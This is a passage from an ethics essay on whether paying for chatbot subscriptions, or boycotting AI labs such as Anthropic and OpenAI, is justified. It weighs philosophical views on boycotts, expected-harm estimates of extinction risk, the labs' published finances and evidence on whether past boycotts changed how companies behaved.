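A boycott can pressure a company or condemn it. Organisers who want to apply pressure have to threaten enough revenue to change the company's behaviour, and whether AI campaigns such as QuitGPT can do this is an empirical question. A boycott meant as condemnation can succeed even if the company never changes. Bedi (2019), in *Boycotting as Ethical Consumerism*, defends boycotts that publicly express dissatisfaction with a company's political statements. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription without telling anyone neither pressures the company in this way nor publicly condemns it.

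The philosopher Claudia Mills questioned boycotts in a 1996 essay, partly because economic pressure can make a company give in without persuading it that it was wrong. This is a serious worry when customers punish a shop for its owner's opinions. It matters less when the complaint is about danger to other people, because a pause in AI development could reduce that danger even if the lab paused only to protect its revenue.

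In a 2012 article on whether ethical consumerism is a form of vigilantism, Waheed Hussain raised a more political objection. He distinguished people who shop for price and quality from people who shop to change society. Matsuo (2023) explains that the second group may be using private means to try to drive out practices they think are wrong. In a democracy everyone has an equal say in shared rules, but in a market people with more money have more power. If rich consumers can force companies to adopt the rules they prefer, they have bypassed their fellow citizens.

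This objection gets part of its force from the fact that people with other aims could use the same tactic. *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* raises the question of whether consumers who may press companies to treat animals better may also press pharmacies over what they stock. Likewise, if customers worried about AI risk may boycott a lab until it pauses development, those impatient with its safety filters may boycott it until it drops them.

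Hussain thought such campaigns could be acceptable if they worked like a first step towards legislation. Campaigners would have to respect basic liberties, appeal to a reasonable idea of the common good, deliberate openly with the people affected, and leave the final decision to the legislature.

Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, call Hussain's position incoherent because it makes the rules depend on motive. If two companies each cancel a $1 million contract with the same lab, one because a rival is cheaper and the other to press for a pause, the lab loses the same amount each time, but only the second company has to meet Hussain's democratic standards. Hussain could reply that only the second is trying to decide how others should behave. But large buyers influence how others behave whether they mean to or not, and it would be odd if they could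 avoid scrutiny by not caring about that influence.

MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend "market vigilantism". They see threatening to withhold purchases from a wrongdoer as one of many ways to improve the world, alongside political activism and volunteering. Pickard also argues that consumers are broadly permitted to buy or refuse to buy for moral reasons. Matsuo takes a middle position that he calls restrained vigilantism. He notes that many people look to consumers to fill gaps where governments struggle to regulate multinational companies.

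Those gaps make Hussain's objection weaker against an AI boycott. A catastrophe could kill people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in American elections, so they aren't bypassing a democratic process open to them when they refuse to buy from an American lab. American customers are in a more awkward position. According to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), President Trump told technology executives in September that the country could not afford to lose its lead over China. Some Americans who boycott for a pause would be working against the policy of their own elected government. They can fairly answer that a president's policy is not a law, and that citizens may oppose it in any lawful way.

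Linda Radzik treats some boycotts as social punishment, in which private people penalize a wrongdoer. She thinks this can be justified. If a boycott is a punishment, though, the people who impose it have to do more than refuse to buy. They should have good evidence of the wrong, keep the penalty in proportion to it, and avoid harming uninvolved people as far as they can.

### Whether Marcus's boycott would be justified

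Taken together, these arguments suggest that organisers of a justified AI boycott would need:

- good evidence of a serious wrong
- a clear demand that the labs could meet, so that everyone would know when the boycott was over
- a target that matches the wrong, with limited harm to bystanders
- support for democratic decisions about AI, rather than a substitute for them
- a reasonable chance of doing good, or a public message if the aim is only to condemn.

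The evidence gives Marcus a fair case. The labs' admissions support his claim that they are taking a grave risk without a plan. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (October 2026) also lists harms already under way, including phishing, fake pornographic images of real people and a wave of hacking. These harms are serious but not catastrophic, and someone persuaded by Amodei's defence of Anthropic would still deny that every lab is acting wrongly.

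His demand is the weakest part of the proposal because it leaves unclear whether labs should stop deploying models or stop building them, and who decides when a model is trustworthy. A lab that stopped deploying its models would have almost nothing to sell, while one that stopped building could go on selling what it has. A clearer demand might be that no lab starts training a more powerful model until outside reviewers, with full access and the right to publish, are confident that they can rule out dangerous misalignment. METR's reviewers had neither that access nor that confidence when they examined Anthropic's risk report.

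The boycott would also cover all generative AI until the whole industry is safe, so a lab would gain nothing by pausing first. Organisers could fix this by exempting any lab that meets the demand. They could also exempt safety researchers, and blind people who rely on chatbots to describe their surroundings.

Marcus does better against Hussain's objection, because he turned to a boycott after pressing for legislation and still hopes for political action. But his answer on China depends on the American government, in which he says he has lost faith. Customers can't sign a treaty, so a boycott could at most show politicians that many voters want one, and only if it were a public campaign that included a treaty among its demands.

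## Where the comparison with sweatshops and factory farms holds

Most of the arguments for the four views come from debates about sweatshops and factory farms, so their strength depends partly on how closely frontier AI resembles those industries. The table compares the three cases on six points.

| | Sweatshops | Factory farms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm happens | Now | Now | In the future, or never |
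| What one purchase could add | A few minutes of exploited work | About one more animal | A slightly higher chance of catastrophe, or an earlier one |
| Where the harm lies | In making the product | In making the product | Mostly in later models that revenue may help to build |
| Consent | Workers may want the jobs | Animals can't consent | Nobody has asked the people at risk |
| Danger to the buyer | None | Little | The same as for everyone else |
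| Alternatives | Sweatshop-free clothes | Humane-certified meat, or plants | No label covers catastrophic risk |

### A harm that may never happen

Hens in crowded sheds are already suffering when a shopper decides whether to buy eggs, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. If it doesn't, customers will not have helped to cause one.

The labs may still be doing wrong today. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has wronged the people he passed, because he put them in danger. Premise 2 is also about imposing a risk, so it could be true even if AI turns out well. The possibility that no harm occurs therefore does little to weaken the view that paying is a way of taking part in a wrong. It also does little to weaken the view based on expected effects, which already multiplies each harm by its probability.

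The evidence of harm is weaker for frontier AI than for factory farms, which helps people who defend paying the labs. Campaigners can film conditions inside a farm, but the feared AI disaster hasn't happened. Someone who thinks the labs' work is safe enough may therefore only be weighing thin evidence differently, whereas someone who denies that caged hens suffer is ignoring good evidence.

AI also does harm now, and some of it closely resembles the harm in sweatshops. People in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere label images and check chatbots' answers, often for contractors rather than for the companies that build the models. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) compares OpenAI with Nike, which at first disowned the conditions in its suppliers' factories. When critics objected that Kenyans were earning less than $2 an hour to filter traumatic material for ChatGPT, OpenAI replied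 in part that a subcontractor managed their pay and mental health. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such contractors. Fairwork, a research project, has rated four of them, all below 5 out of 10. In a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, reported in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover their living and work costs. A customer who thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible could still be complicit in this, for the same reasons as someone who buys a sweatshop shirt. Zwolinski's defence, that the workers prefer these jobs to their other options, would also apply.

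### Many separate harms and one catastrophe

A shopper whose purchases lead farms to raise 20 more chickens has added 20 lives of suffering. But human extinction either happens or it doesn't, so an AI company's customer can only make it slightly more likely or bring it slightly closer.

Even a very small change could matter. Suppose extinction were certain to happen one day, and one customer's payments brought it forward by a second. Eight billion people would each lose a second, or about 250 years of life in total.

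The same is true of probability. If a payment raised the chance of killing all 8 billion people by 1 in 8 billion, its expected effect would be:

(1 ÷ 8 billion) × 8 billion deaths = 1 death

On this calculation, the payment is as bad as one that is certain to kill one person. But nobody could tell whether the true probability was 1 in 8 billion or a million times smaller. The table shows how much difference this makes when each expected death is valued at $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use.

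| Added chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected harm in money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | $10 million |
| 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 8 quadrillion | 0.000001 | $10 |

A chatbot subscription looks indefensible in the first two rows, but in the third, the harm is smaller than what many subscribers gain in a month.

*Cancelling GPT subscription*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that paying OpenAI $20 a month has only a tiny chance of leading to unsafe AI. But it argues that the possible harm is so vast that paying might be "by far the most horrific act" many people regularly commit.

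Some philosophers distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of getting any extra years, and dies that night.

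Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has an unattractive implication here. A reckless theory requires giving up a guaranteed benefit, however large, for a minute chance of a greater one. A timid theory may require turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They think similar problems arise with harms.

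One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that refusing to gamble on them has worse implications than accepting such gambles. If we refuse, the right choice today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people can reasonably put decision theory aside when it leads to paradox.

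Ignoring small probabilities seems wrong when many people each add one. If 10 million customers each raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 billion, together they would raise it by 1 in 800. A rule telling each customer to ignore their own contribution would excuse them all. The AI case also differs from the devil's offers because the stakes are fixed at 8 billion deaths, while his prizes grow without limit. This difference is much smaller for longtermists, who give great weight to all the people who might live in the far future. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) explains that those people could be so numerous that even a tiny chance of affecting their lives outweighs all of an act's near-term effects.

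So the view based on expected effects still holds despite this difference, but it gives a single customer much less guidance about AI than about chicken. This difference matters less for the view that customers should act together, because people can discuss whether a 1 in 800 risk is acceptable without knowing how much each subscription adds to it.

Climate change may be a closer comparison than meat. A post on Oxford University Press's blog argues that people must stop eating meat altogether but need only reduce their carbon emissions, because no single flight does harm. If AI is like flying, a worried customer could use it less without giving it up. But this depends on the claim that one flight is harmless, which anyone who counts a small increase in risk as a harm will reject. Lawford-Smith considers a stricter compromise, under which people may take a minor risk of causing injustice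 for morally important ends. She thinks shopping rarely serves such ends. A safety researcher's experiments might qualify, but planning meals with a chatbot probably wouldn't.

### Buying a product or funding the next one

A shirt is sewn before the shopper buys it, and a chatbot is built before the customer subscribes. But if METR's reviewers are right, today's models carry little risk of catastrophe. In the LessWrong discussion *How should one feel morally about using chatbots?*, one commenter wrote that using a chatbot would be wrong if it directly endangered humanity or if it brought in resources that helped build a model that would. The commenter did not think using ChatGPT directly endangered humanity. Whether it helps build a dangerous model depends on how revenue turns into research.

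This difference hardly matters to people who judge a purchase by its expected effects. The chicken in the shop is already dead, so buying it can affect only birds that haven't hatched yet.

The fact that no AI catastrophe has happened yet matters more to the view that paying is taking part. Lawford-Smith points out that someone who buys a sweatshop shirt both overlooks what has already happened to the worker and encourages the company to do it again. Leaving aside the data workers, an AI customer has no past victims of a catastrophe to overlook. The person who started the LessWrong discussion compared using a chatbot to eating at the best restaurant in town when its owner had killed your family and got away with it. Most people would refuse to eat there, even if their meal harmed nobody. One commenter objected that ChatGPT's developers were reckless rather than malicious, and another replied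 that most people would avoid a reckless killer's restaurant too. That reply is fair, but it still compares the labs, which have not caused a catastrophe, to an owner who has already killed someone.

Paying for AI may therefore be less like shopping than like donating to a lab's research and getting a chatbot as a thank-you gift. That might make it worse than buying a shirt, because people usually donate to help a project succeed. But most subscribers don't pay for that reason. They would leave if the chatbot stopped working, while a donor might give more. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* argues that it is hard to see a purchase as joining in a group's wrongdoing, but that it still contributes causally to the wrong, even when other purchases would have been enough without it.

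A closer comparison, which a commenter put to Martin, is a vegetarian meal whose profits help a restaurant sell more meat. On her account, a diner who foresees this but only wants dinner doesn't seem complicit. Subscribers could use the same defence if the dangerous future model were a different kind of product from today's chatbot. But labs sell each new model as a better version of the last, so subscribing looks more like buying chicken, which helps pay for a bigger chicken farm.

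Budolfson's test of how essential the harm is to the product helps to excuse chatbot subscribers, but it also helps to excuse people who buy factory-farmed eggs. Budolfson (2015), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, uses it to explain why many vegetarians eat eggs and dairy products from factory farms, although he says laying hens and dairy cows suffer far more than beef cattle. Farmers could produce eggs without cruelty, so the cruelty isn't essential to the eggs. Anyone who thinks this is a poor excuse for buying eggs from caged hens should hesitate to use it as an excuse for paying for a chatbot.

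This difference does make offsetting easier to defend. In the 2024 forum debate, a commenter who favoured offsetting said that meat raises a separate concern about killing and eating a sentient creature, which a donation doesn't remove. The commenter thought that with AI, only the customer's effect on the risk mattered, so a large enough donation could reverse that effect.

### Consent and shared danger

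AI is closer to factory farming than to sweatshops on consent, because neither the hens nor the people at risk from AI agreed to what is imposed on them. This weakens the argument from mutually beneficial trade but does not affect the argument for supporting a careful lab.

A lab could not ask 8 billion people one by one for their consent, and if everyone had to agree, a single refusal would stop it. Societies usually settle such questions through politics, as when a parliament decides whether to allow nuclear power. If consent to AI risk must also come through politics, customers who object have a reason to press for laws as well as cancel their subscriptions, which supports the view that they should act together.

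Unlike sweatshop shoppers, AI customers are also in danger themselves. That does little to make paying more acceptable, because they aren't risking only their own lives, just as a speeding driver also endangers pedestrians. A subscriber gets all the benefit of their subscription, while nearly all the expected harm from it falls on other people.

Sharing a danger is fairer when everyone who bears it also benefits. Drivers endanger one another, but most also want to use the roads. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion said that over a billion people use chatbots. That leaves almost 7 billion who share the risk without using them, though some may benefit from discoveries that chatbots help others make.

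Customers are themselves in danger, so they have a selfish reason to organise that shoppers who boycott sweatshops lack. But if a campaign makes AI safer, it protects people who kept paying for their chatbots as much as those who gave them up. Each customer may therefore prefer to let others do the boycotting. The shared danger gives campaigners many more people to recruit, but it doesn't make recruiting them much easier.

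### What a customer could buy instead

Budolfson imagines that an evil cartel grows most of the world's corn with slave labour, while a cooperative of ethical farmers sells corn for a dollar more a bag. Shoppers would have strong reasons to avoid the cartel's corn, but not to give up corn altogether. Real shoppers can already make a similar choice with clothes and meat, if they can afford it.

Lawford-Smith thinks the lack of such a choice can make a purchase less voluntary. If avoiding complicity would demand too much, people may instead have a duty to do something about the injustice. This excuse is weaker for chatbots than for clothes, which few people can go without. Most subscribers managed without a chatbot until a few years ago. The excuse is stronger for a company that can't compete without AI.

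AI customers have several partial substitutes:

- **A more cautious lab.** The writer who cancelled ChatGPT in 2024 subscribed to Claude instead, and was ready to leave Anthropic too if it failed on safety. But no independent body certifies a lab as safe, and the cautious lab is still building frontier models. A blogger who would choose Claude over ChatGPT still suspects, in *AI’s chicken sandwich problem*, that the most ethical answer is "none of the above".
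- **An open model.** Someone who runs a free model on their own computer pays no lab for it. This is the nearest thing to the cooperative's corn for a person who mainly wants to avoid funding the race. However, Widder and Wong note that making powerful AI freely available can itself cause harm.
- **A rating for labour conditions.** Fairwork's scores are the closest thing to a fair-trade label, but they cover data-work contractors and say nothing about catastrophic risk. Customers can't easily connect them to a chatbot either. According to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labelling services they used.

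A good AI safety label would help people who want to reward a careful lab, and the case for rewarding one is weaker without it. But a label could do less for AI than it does for meat. A humane farm spares its own animals regardless of how other farms treat theirs, while a careful lab doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe that a rival causes, unless its example or the law makes the rival more careful too.

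## Whether a payment speeds up the next model

A payment can bring a dangerous model closer only if the money leads the lab to do more research or to do it sooner. Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether it did, because the labs kept their accounts private. Anthropic's prospectus now shows how the company spent its money in the first half of 2026, and news reports of what OpenAI told its investors give a rougher picture of OpenAI's spending.

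### Where a customer's money goes

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in those six months, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by use, according to Kahn. It spent $2.4 billion on computing to answer customers' queries and four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing for research and future models. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million. Total operating costs were therefore just under $17 billion, of which about $4.9 billion went to staff, sales and everything else.

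If every payment had the same share in these costs, a $20 subscription would break down like this:

| Use of the money | Per $20 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Computing to serve customers | $2.95 |
| Computing for research and future models | $11.91 |
| Staff, sales and other costs | $5.99 |
| Total | $20.85 |

The extra 85 cents came from investors or savings.

OpenAI depends much more heavily on investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of its revenue now came from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI began showing advertisements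 in February and by August expected them to earn $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion, but that figure includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

The table shows averages, so the $11.91 for research does not mean that Anthropic spends that much more on research when one more person subscribes. The marginal effect, meaning the change caused by one extra dollar of revenue, could be larger, much smaller or zero.

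Spending at both labs rises with revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its operating expenses grew by $6.9 billion. About $2 billion of that was a noncash charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI's revenue grew by $3.3 billion and its costs by about $4.1 billion. But we can't tell from these figures whether the revenue caused the spending. A popular new model brings in customers and also costs more to run, and labs order computing long before the customers who will pay for it arrive.

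### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Whether Anthropic needs its customers' money depends partly on how much it has already committed to spend. Published totals for these commitments range from $475 billion to $895 billion, mainly because they cover different contracts. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) adds up seven contracts described in the October prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the total from an amended version Anthropic filed a week later.

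| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Computing bought from cloud companies | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | A rounded total for all computing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed in October | EconoTimes |

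The amount promised to Google's cloud business also grew, from $114.5 billion in the first filing to $121.3 billion in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Only a small part of the $895.4 billion is due soon. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is for deals that are conditional or can still be terminated. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed sum.

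### The case that labs don't need the money

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The remaining money is more than 13 times what it spent on research computing in the first half of 2026, so it could have kept up that spending for over six years without any customers, if it had no other expenses. Tully, who counts only cash and short-term investments, puts the figure at $122 billion. By the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion, including available credit. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found that in June only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash.

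A lab that runs short of money can also sell shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November. That was nearly five times its revenue for the previous quarter, and about 340 million subscribers would each have to pay $20 a month for a year to match it.

OpenAI has kept expanding while losing more than it earns, so its revenue clearly doesn't set the limit on its spending. Its investors do.

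A single subscription is also tiny beside the revenue that labs choose to give up. Lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which is what 10 million subscribers pay in three months. Managers who approve discounts on that scale seem unlikely to cut a research project because one person cancelled.

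Investors' money is thus a buffer, like the slack in Budolfson's supply chains. Unlike a supermarket shopper, an Anthropic customer can look up the size of the buffer, which is well over $100 billion.

### The case that they do

Anthropic's cash looks less impressive beside its spending commitments. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, which Kahn quotes, that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" because otherwise it will not have the cash to meet them. Many of its computing contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Tully estimates that 70% of the value of the seven contracts, or about $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Williams thinks Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend.

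A rough calculation shows how far the reserves would stretch. Suppose revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030:

- Revenue over those 17 quarters would come to about $288 billion.
- The $146.6 billion of cash and credit, and the $81.3 billion from the share sale, would bring the total to about $516 billion.
- After paying the $447.5 billion due by then, Anthropic would have about $69 billion left for every other cost, or $4 billion a quarter.

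The company could probably pay its bills on those terms, since its costs other than computing were about $2.4 billion a quarter in early 2026. But it would reach 2031 with little in reserve and almost $450 billion still to pay. It could hardly order more computing for research, and it would be under pressure to cancel whatever it could. If its revenue doubled instead, it would avoid this problem.

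The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different things. Anthropic does not need any particular customer's money this year, but it needs its customers together to pay far more over the rest of the decade. Customers do finance frontier development, though whether any one of them makes a difference to it is still an open question.

### Cash and signal

A payment gives a lab cash and adds to the evidence that people want its products. The evidence could matter more than the cash, because investors have much more money than customers.

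Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion at an annual rate. If the amount investors paid for new shares in November rose in proportion to that figure, each dollar of annual revenue brought in another $1.20 of investment. A subscriber who pays $240 a year would then have attracted another $288 from investors.

This is another average, and it is probably too high. Investors in a young company care about revenue growth as well as revenue. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but Mowshowitz, judging from prediction markets, thought the news lowered the company's expected value by only about 4%, because investors already knew it had been through a difficult period. Anthropic reports revenue to the nearest million dollars. A subscriber's $60 a quarter has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of changing the last digit, and no investor will buy or sell because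 revenue was $16,957 million rather than $16,956 million.

Revenue seems to work as a signal to investors when the amounts are large. When OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, some people took it as evidence of a bubble, according to Landymore. OpenAI has good reason to fear that conclusion because it loses over $10 billion a quarter.

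Investors also learn from the signal what kind of product sells. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits the recovery to demand for newer models and business products. Anthropic attributes its growth to new models and products too. An investor who reads this will conclude that a lab must keep releasing better models to make money.

Rivals also see the signal that customers' payments send. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If customers' money helps Anthropic lead, it may also speed up work at OpenAI and Google.

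### When one customer leaves

A lab that loses a customer has spare computing capacity and may cut its prices to sell it to someone else. How much of the lost revenue it recovers depends on the elasticity of demand. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, puts the short-run elasticity for language models at slightly above one, a preliminary estimate.

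Suppose a customer who uses 1% of a lab's capacity leaves, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.1. The lab can sell the freed capacity to other customers by cutting its price about 0.9%. It then sells as much as before at the lower price, so it still loses about 90 cents of each dollar the departing customer paid. If the lab's income is what matters, other people's purchases offset less of the effect of leaving than they do with chicken.

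The lab would lose nothing if it had a queue of customers willing to pay the full price. Anthropic may have been close to this in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it says cost far more than its long-term ones. A company with spare capacity would have had little reason to do that.

The freed capacity could also go to the lab's own researchers. On the average figures, serving a $20 subscriber takes about $2.95 worth of computing. If the lab has already paid for that computing and can't return it, a cancellation costs the lab $20 and gives its researchers $2.95 worth of extra computing. For a lab with plenty of money and too few chips, the extra computing could matter more than the lost income, in which case cancelling would speed up research very slightly. This is most likely in the weeks after a customer leaves. Over several years,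 the lab can adjust how much computing it orders, so the lost income matters more.

Chip shortages also weaken the effect of money. When factories can't make more chips, a lab with extra money can get more only by outbidding another buyer. If that buyer is a rival lab, the first lab's research speeds up while the rival's slows down, and the field as a whole may move no faster.

### What a six-week delay achieves

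In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. The delay is a useful comparison because it disrupts a lab's plans much more than any single customer could.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is this small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

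Restricting how a lab uses its models seems to achieve more. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on the next. The group estimates that keeping this up would delay AI able to match the best human researchers by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers could go on using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

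These numbers all come from one model with wide margins of error, and they apply to a period in which AI does much of the research. But they suggest that a lab's rules for using what it has built affect the danger more than the start date of a training run, which money can bring forward.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts a little against the idea that a lab has to rush to keep its investors.

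### The $20 subscriber

The expected harm from a payment is the product of three things:

payment × development per extra dollar × risk per unit of development

It is convenient to measure development by how many seconds sooner dangerous capabilities arrive. The payment is $240 a year. The other two factors need assumptions, so it helps to try a low and a high value for each.

Anthropic's research computing cost about $54 million a day in the first half of 2026. The high assumption is that an extra dollar is spent like the average dollar, so 60 cents of it buys research computing, and that each extra $54 million of research computing brings the danger a full day closer. The subscriber's $240 would then bring it forward by 0.23 seconds, or about a thousandth of a second per dollar.

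Under the low assumptions, only one cent of each extra dollar reaches research, because the lab has so much cash that it hardly adjusts its plans, and a day's worth of computing brings the danger only 0.06 of a day closer. The second figure is the ratio of 2.5 days to six weeks in the AI Futures Project's estimate. This uses the ratio loosely, since the delay affects only pretraining and extra money could go to any part of research. The subscriber then brings the danger forward by 0.00023 seconds, about a millionth of a second per dollar.

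**Risk per second.** An earlier arrival does harm mainly by leaving less time to prepare. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under the high assumption, losing a year raises the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points, which is 800 million expected deaths, or about 25 for each second lost. Under the low assumption, losing a year raises the chance by 1 in 100,000, or 0.0025 expected deaths for each second lost.

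| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in a year | $240 | $240 |
| Time by which the danger comes sooner | 0.00023 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Expected deaths per second | 0.0025 | 25 |
| Expected deaths from the payment | 0.0000006 | 6 |
| Harm at $10 million per death | $6 | $60 million |

The subscription is easy to defend under the low assumptions, at least for someone who gains $960 a year from it. Under the high assumptions, it would be among the worst ways an ordinary person could spend $240.

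The high figure for development is hard to believe. It rests on the assumptions that doubling the computing doubles the speed of research, and that rivals and chip shortages don't affect when the next model arrives. But the subscription passes only if the figures for development and risk are both low. With the low figure for development and the high one for risk, the payment would still cause about 0.006 expected deaths, a harm of nearly $60,000. With the high figure for development and the low one for risk, the harm would be about $6,000.

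A person who shares Amodei's view of the danger but pays for a chatbot anyway therefore needs to believe that less than about a sixtieth of a cent of each extra dollar reaches research, since otherwise the harm would not fall below $960. That is quite a strong assumption, but not an absurd one given Anthropic's reserves. It would hold if the lab had already decided what to spend and only a large fall in revenue could change that decision. But then there would be some small chance that this customer's money determined whether the fall was large enough, which is the threshold problem again.

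The risk factor is the least known of the three. Subscribers can find the size of the payment on a bank statement. Economists could learn more about the second factor by watching how a lab's research budget changes after a bad quarter, now that Anthropic publishes quarterly results. No comparable data could show how much safer the world would be if dangerous AI arrived a day later. Even the direction of the effect is disputed. If Amodei is right about the race to the top, money that speeds up Anthropic might lower the risk, and the subscription would then count as saving lives in the calculation.

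### The company that spends $1 million

The calculation is the same per dollar for a company that spends $1 million a year, so each result is about 4,200 times the subscriber's.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Time by which the danger comes sooner | 1 second | 16 minutes |
| Expected deaths from the payment | 0.0024 | 24,000 |
| Harm at $10 million per death | $24,000 | $240 billion |

If the assumptions about development and risk are both low, the harm is about 2.4% of what the company pays. Most companies probably gain more than that from the purchase, or they would not make it. If the development assumption is low but the risk assumption is high, the harm is about $240 million, and hardly any business could justify the purchase.

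The company has less reason than the subscriber to think that the buffer absorbs its money. Its $250,000 a quarter has a 1 in 4 chance of changing the last digit of Anthropic's reported revenue. It also adds one to the count of customers that each brought in over $1 million in the past year, which Anthropic reported to investors in its prospectus as more than 1,900.

The million-dollar company is still a small customer. About 250 others spend more than $10 million a year. The five largest supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reports, or an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. The million-dollar company is almost as small relative to one of them as the subscriber is relative to the company. If one of those five left, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue, and its managers would have to consider whether they could still afford their planned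 research.

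## Whether boycotts change what companies do

Losing one customer rarely matters to a lab, but in a boycott many customers leave and the lab also gets bad publicity. Research on earlier boycotts suggests that the publicity often matters more than the lost sales.

### What earlier boycotts achieved

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used newspaper reports of boycotts against American corporations between 1990 and 2005 to study why some boycotted companies give in and others don't. King expected boycotts to threaten a company's sales and reputation through press coverage. As expected, boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation and sales had already suffered. The study covers only boycotts that newspapers reported, so it provides little evidence about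 unreported ones, which probably achieved less.

Protests can also cost companies money. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) reports that sales fell 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s. Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. Universities caused much of that loss by ending contracts for clothes with their logos, and the company agreed to rehire the workers.

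Workers don't necessarily gain when a brand loses sales, so Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse's *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010) looks at wages instead. It uses records from Indonesian factories in the 1990s, when activists were campaigning against Nike, Adidas and Reebok over conditions there, and compares the textile, shoe and clothing plants they targeted with other plants. Wages rose more at the targeted plants. The study found no significant loss of jobs overall, although profits fell and smaller plants became more likely to close. Peng and Powell, by contrast, attribute job losses in Bangladesh partly to boycotts. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the activists in the Indonesian campaigns wanted the brands to stay in the country and pay more.

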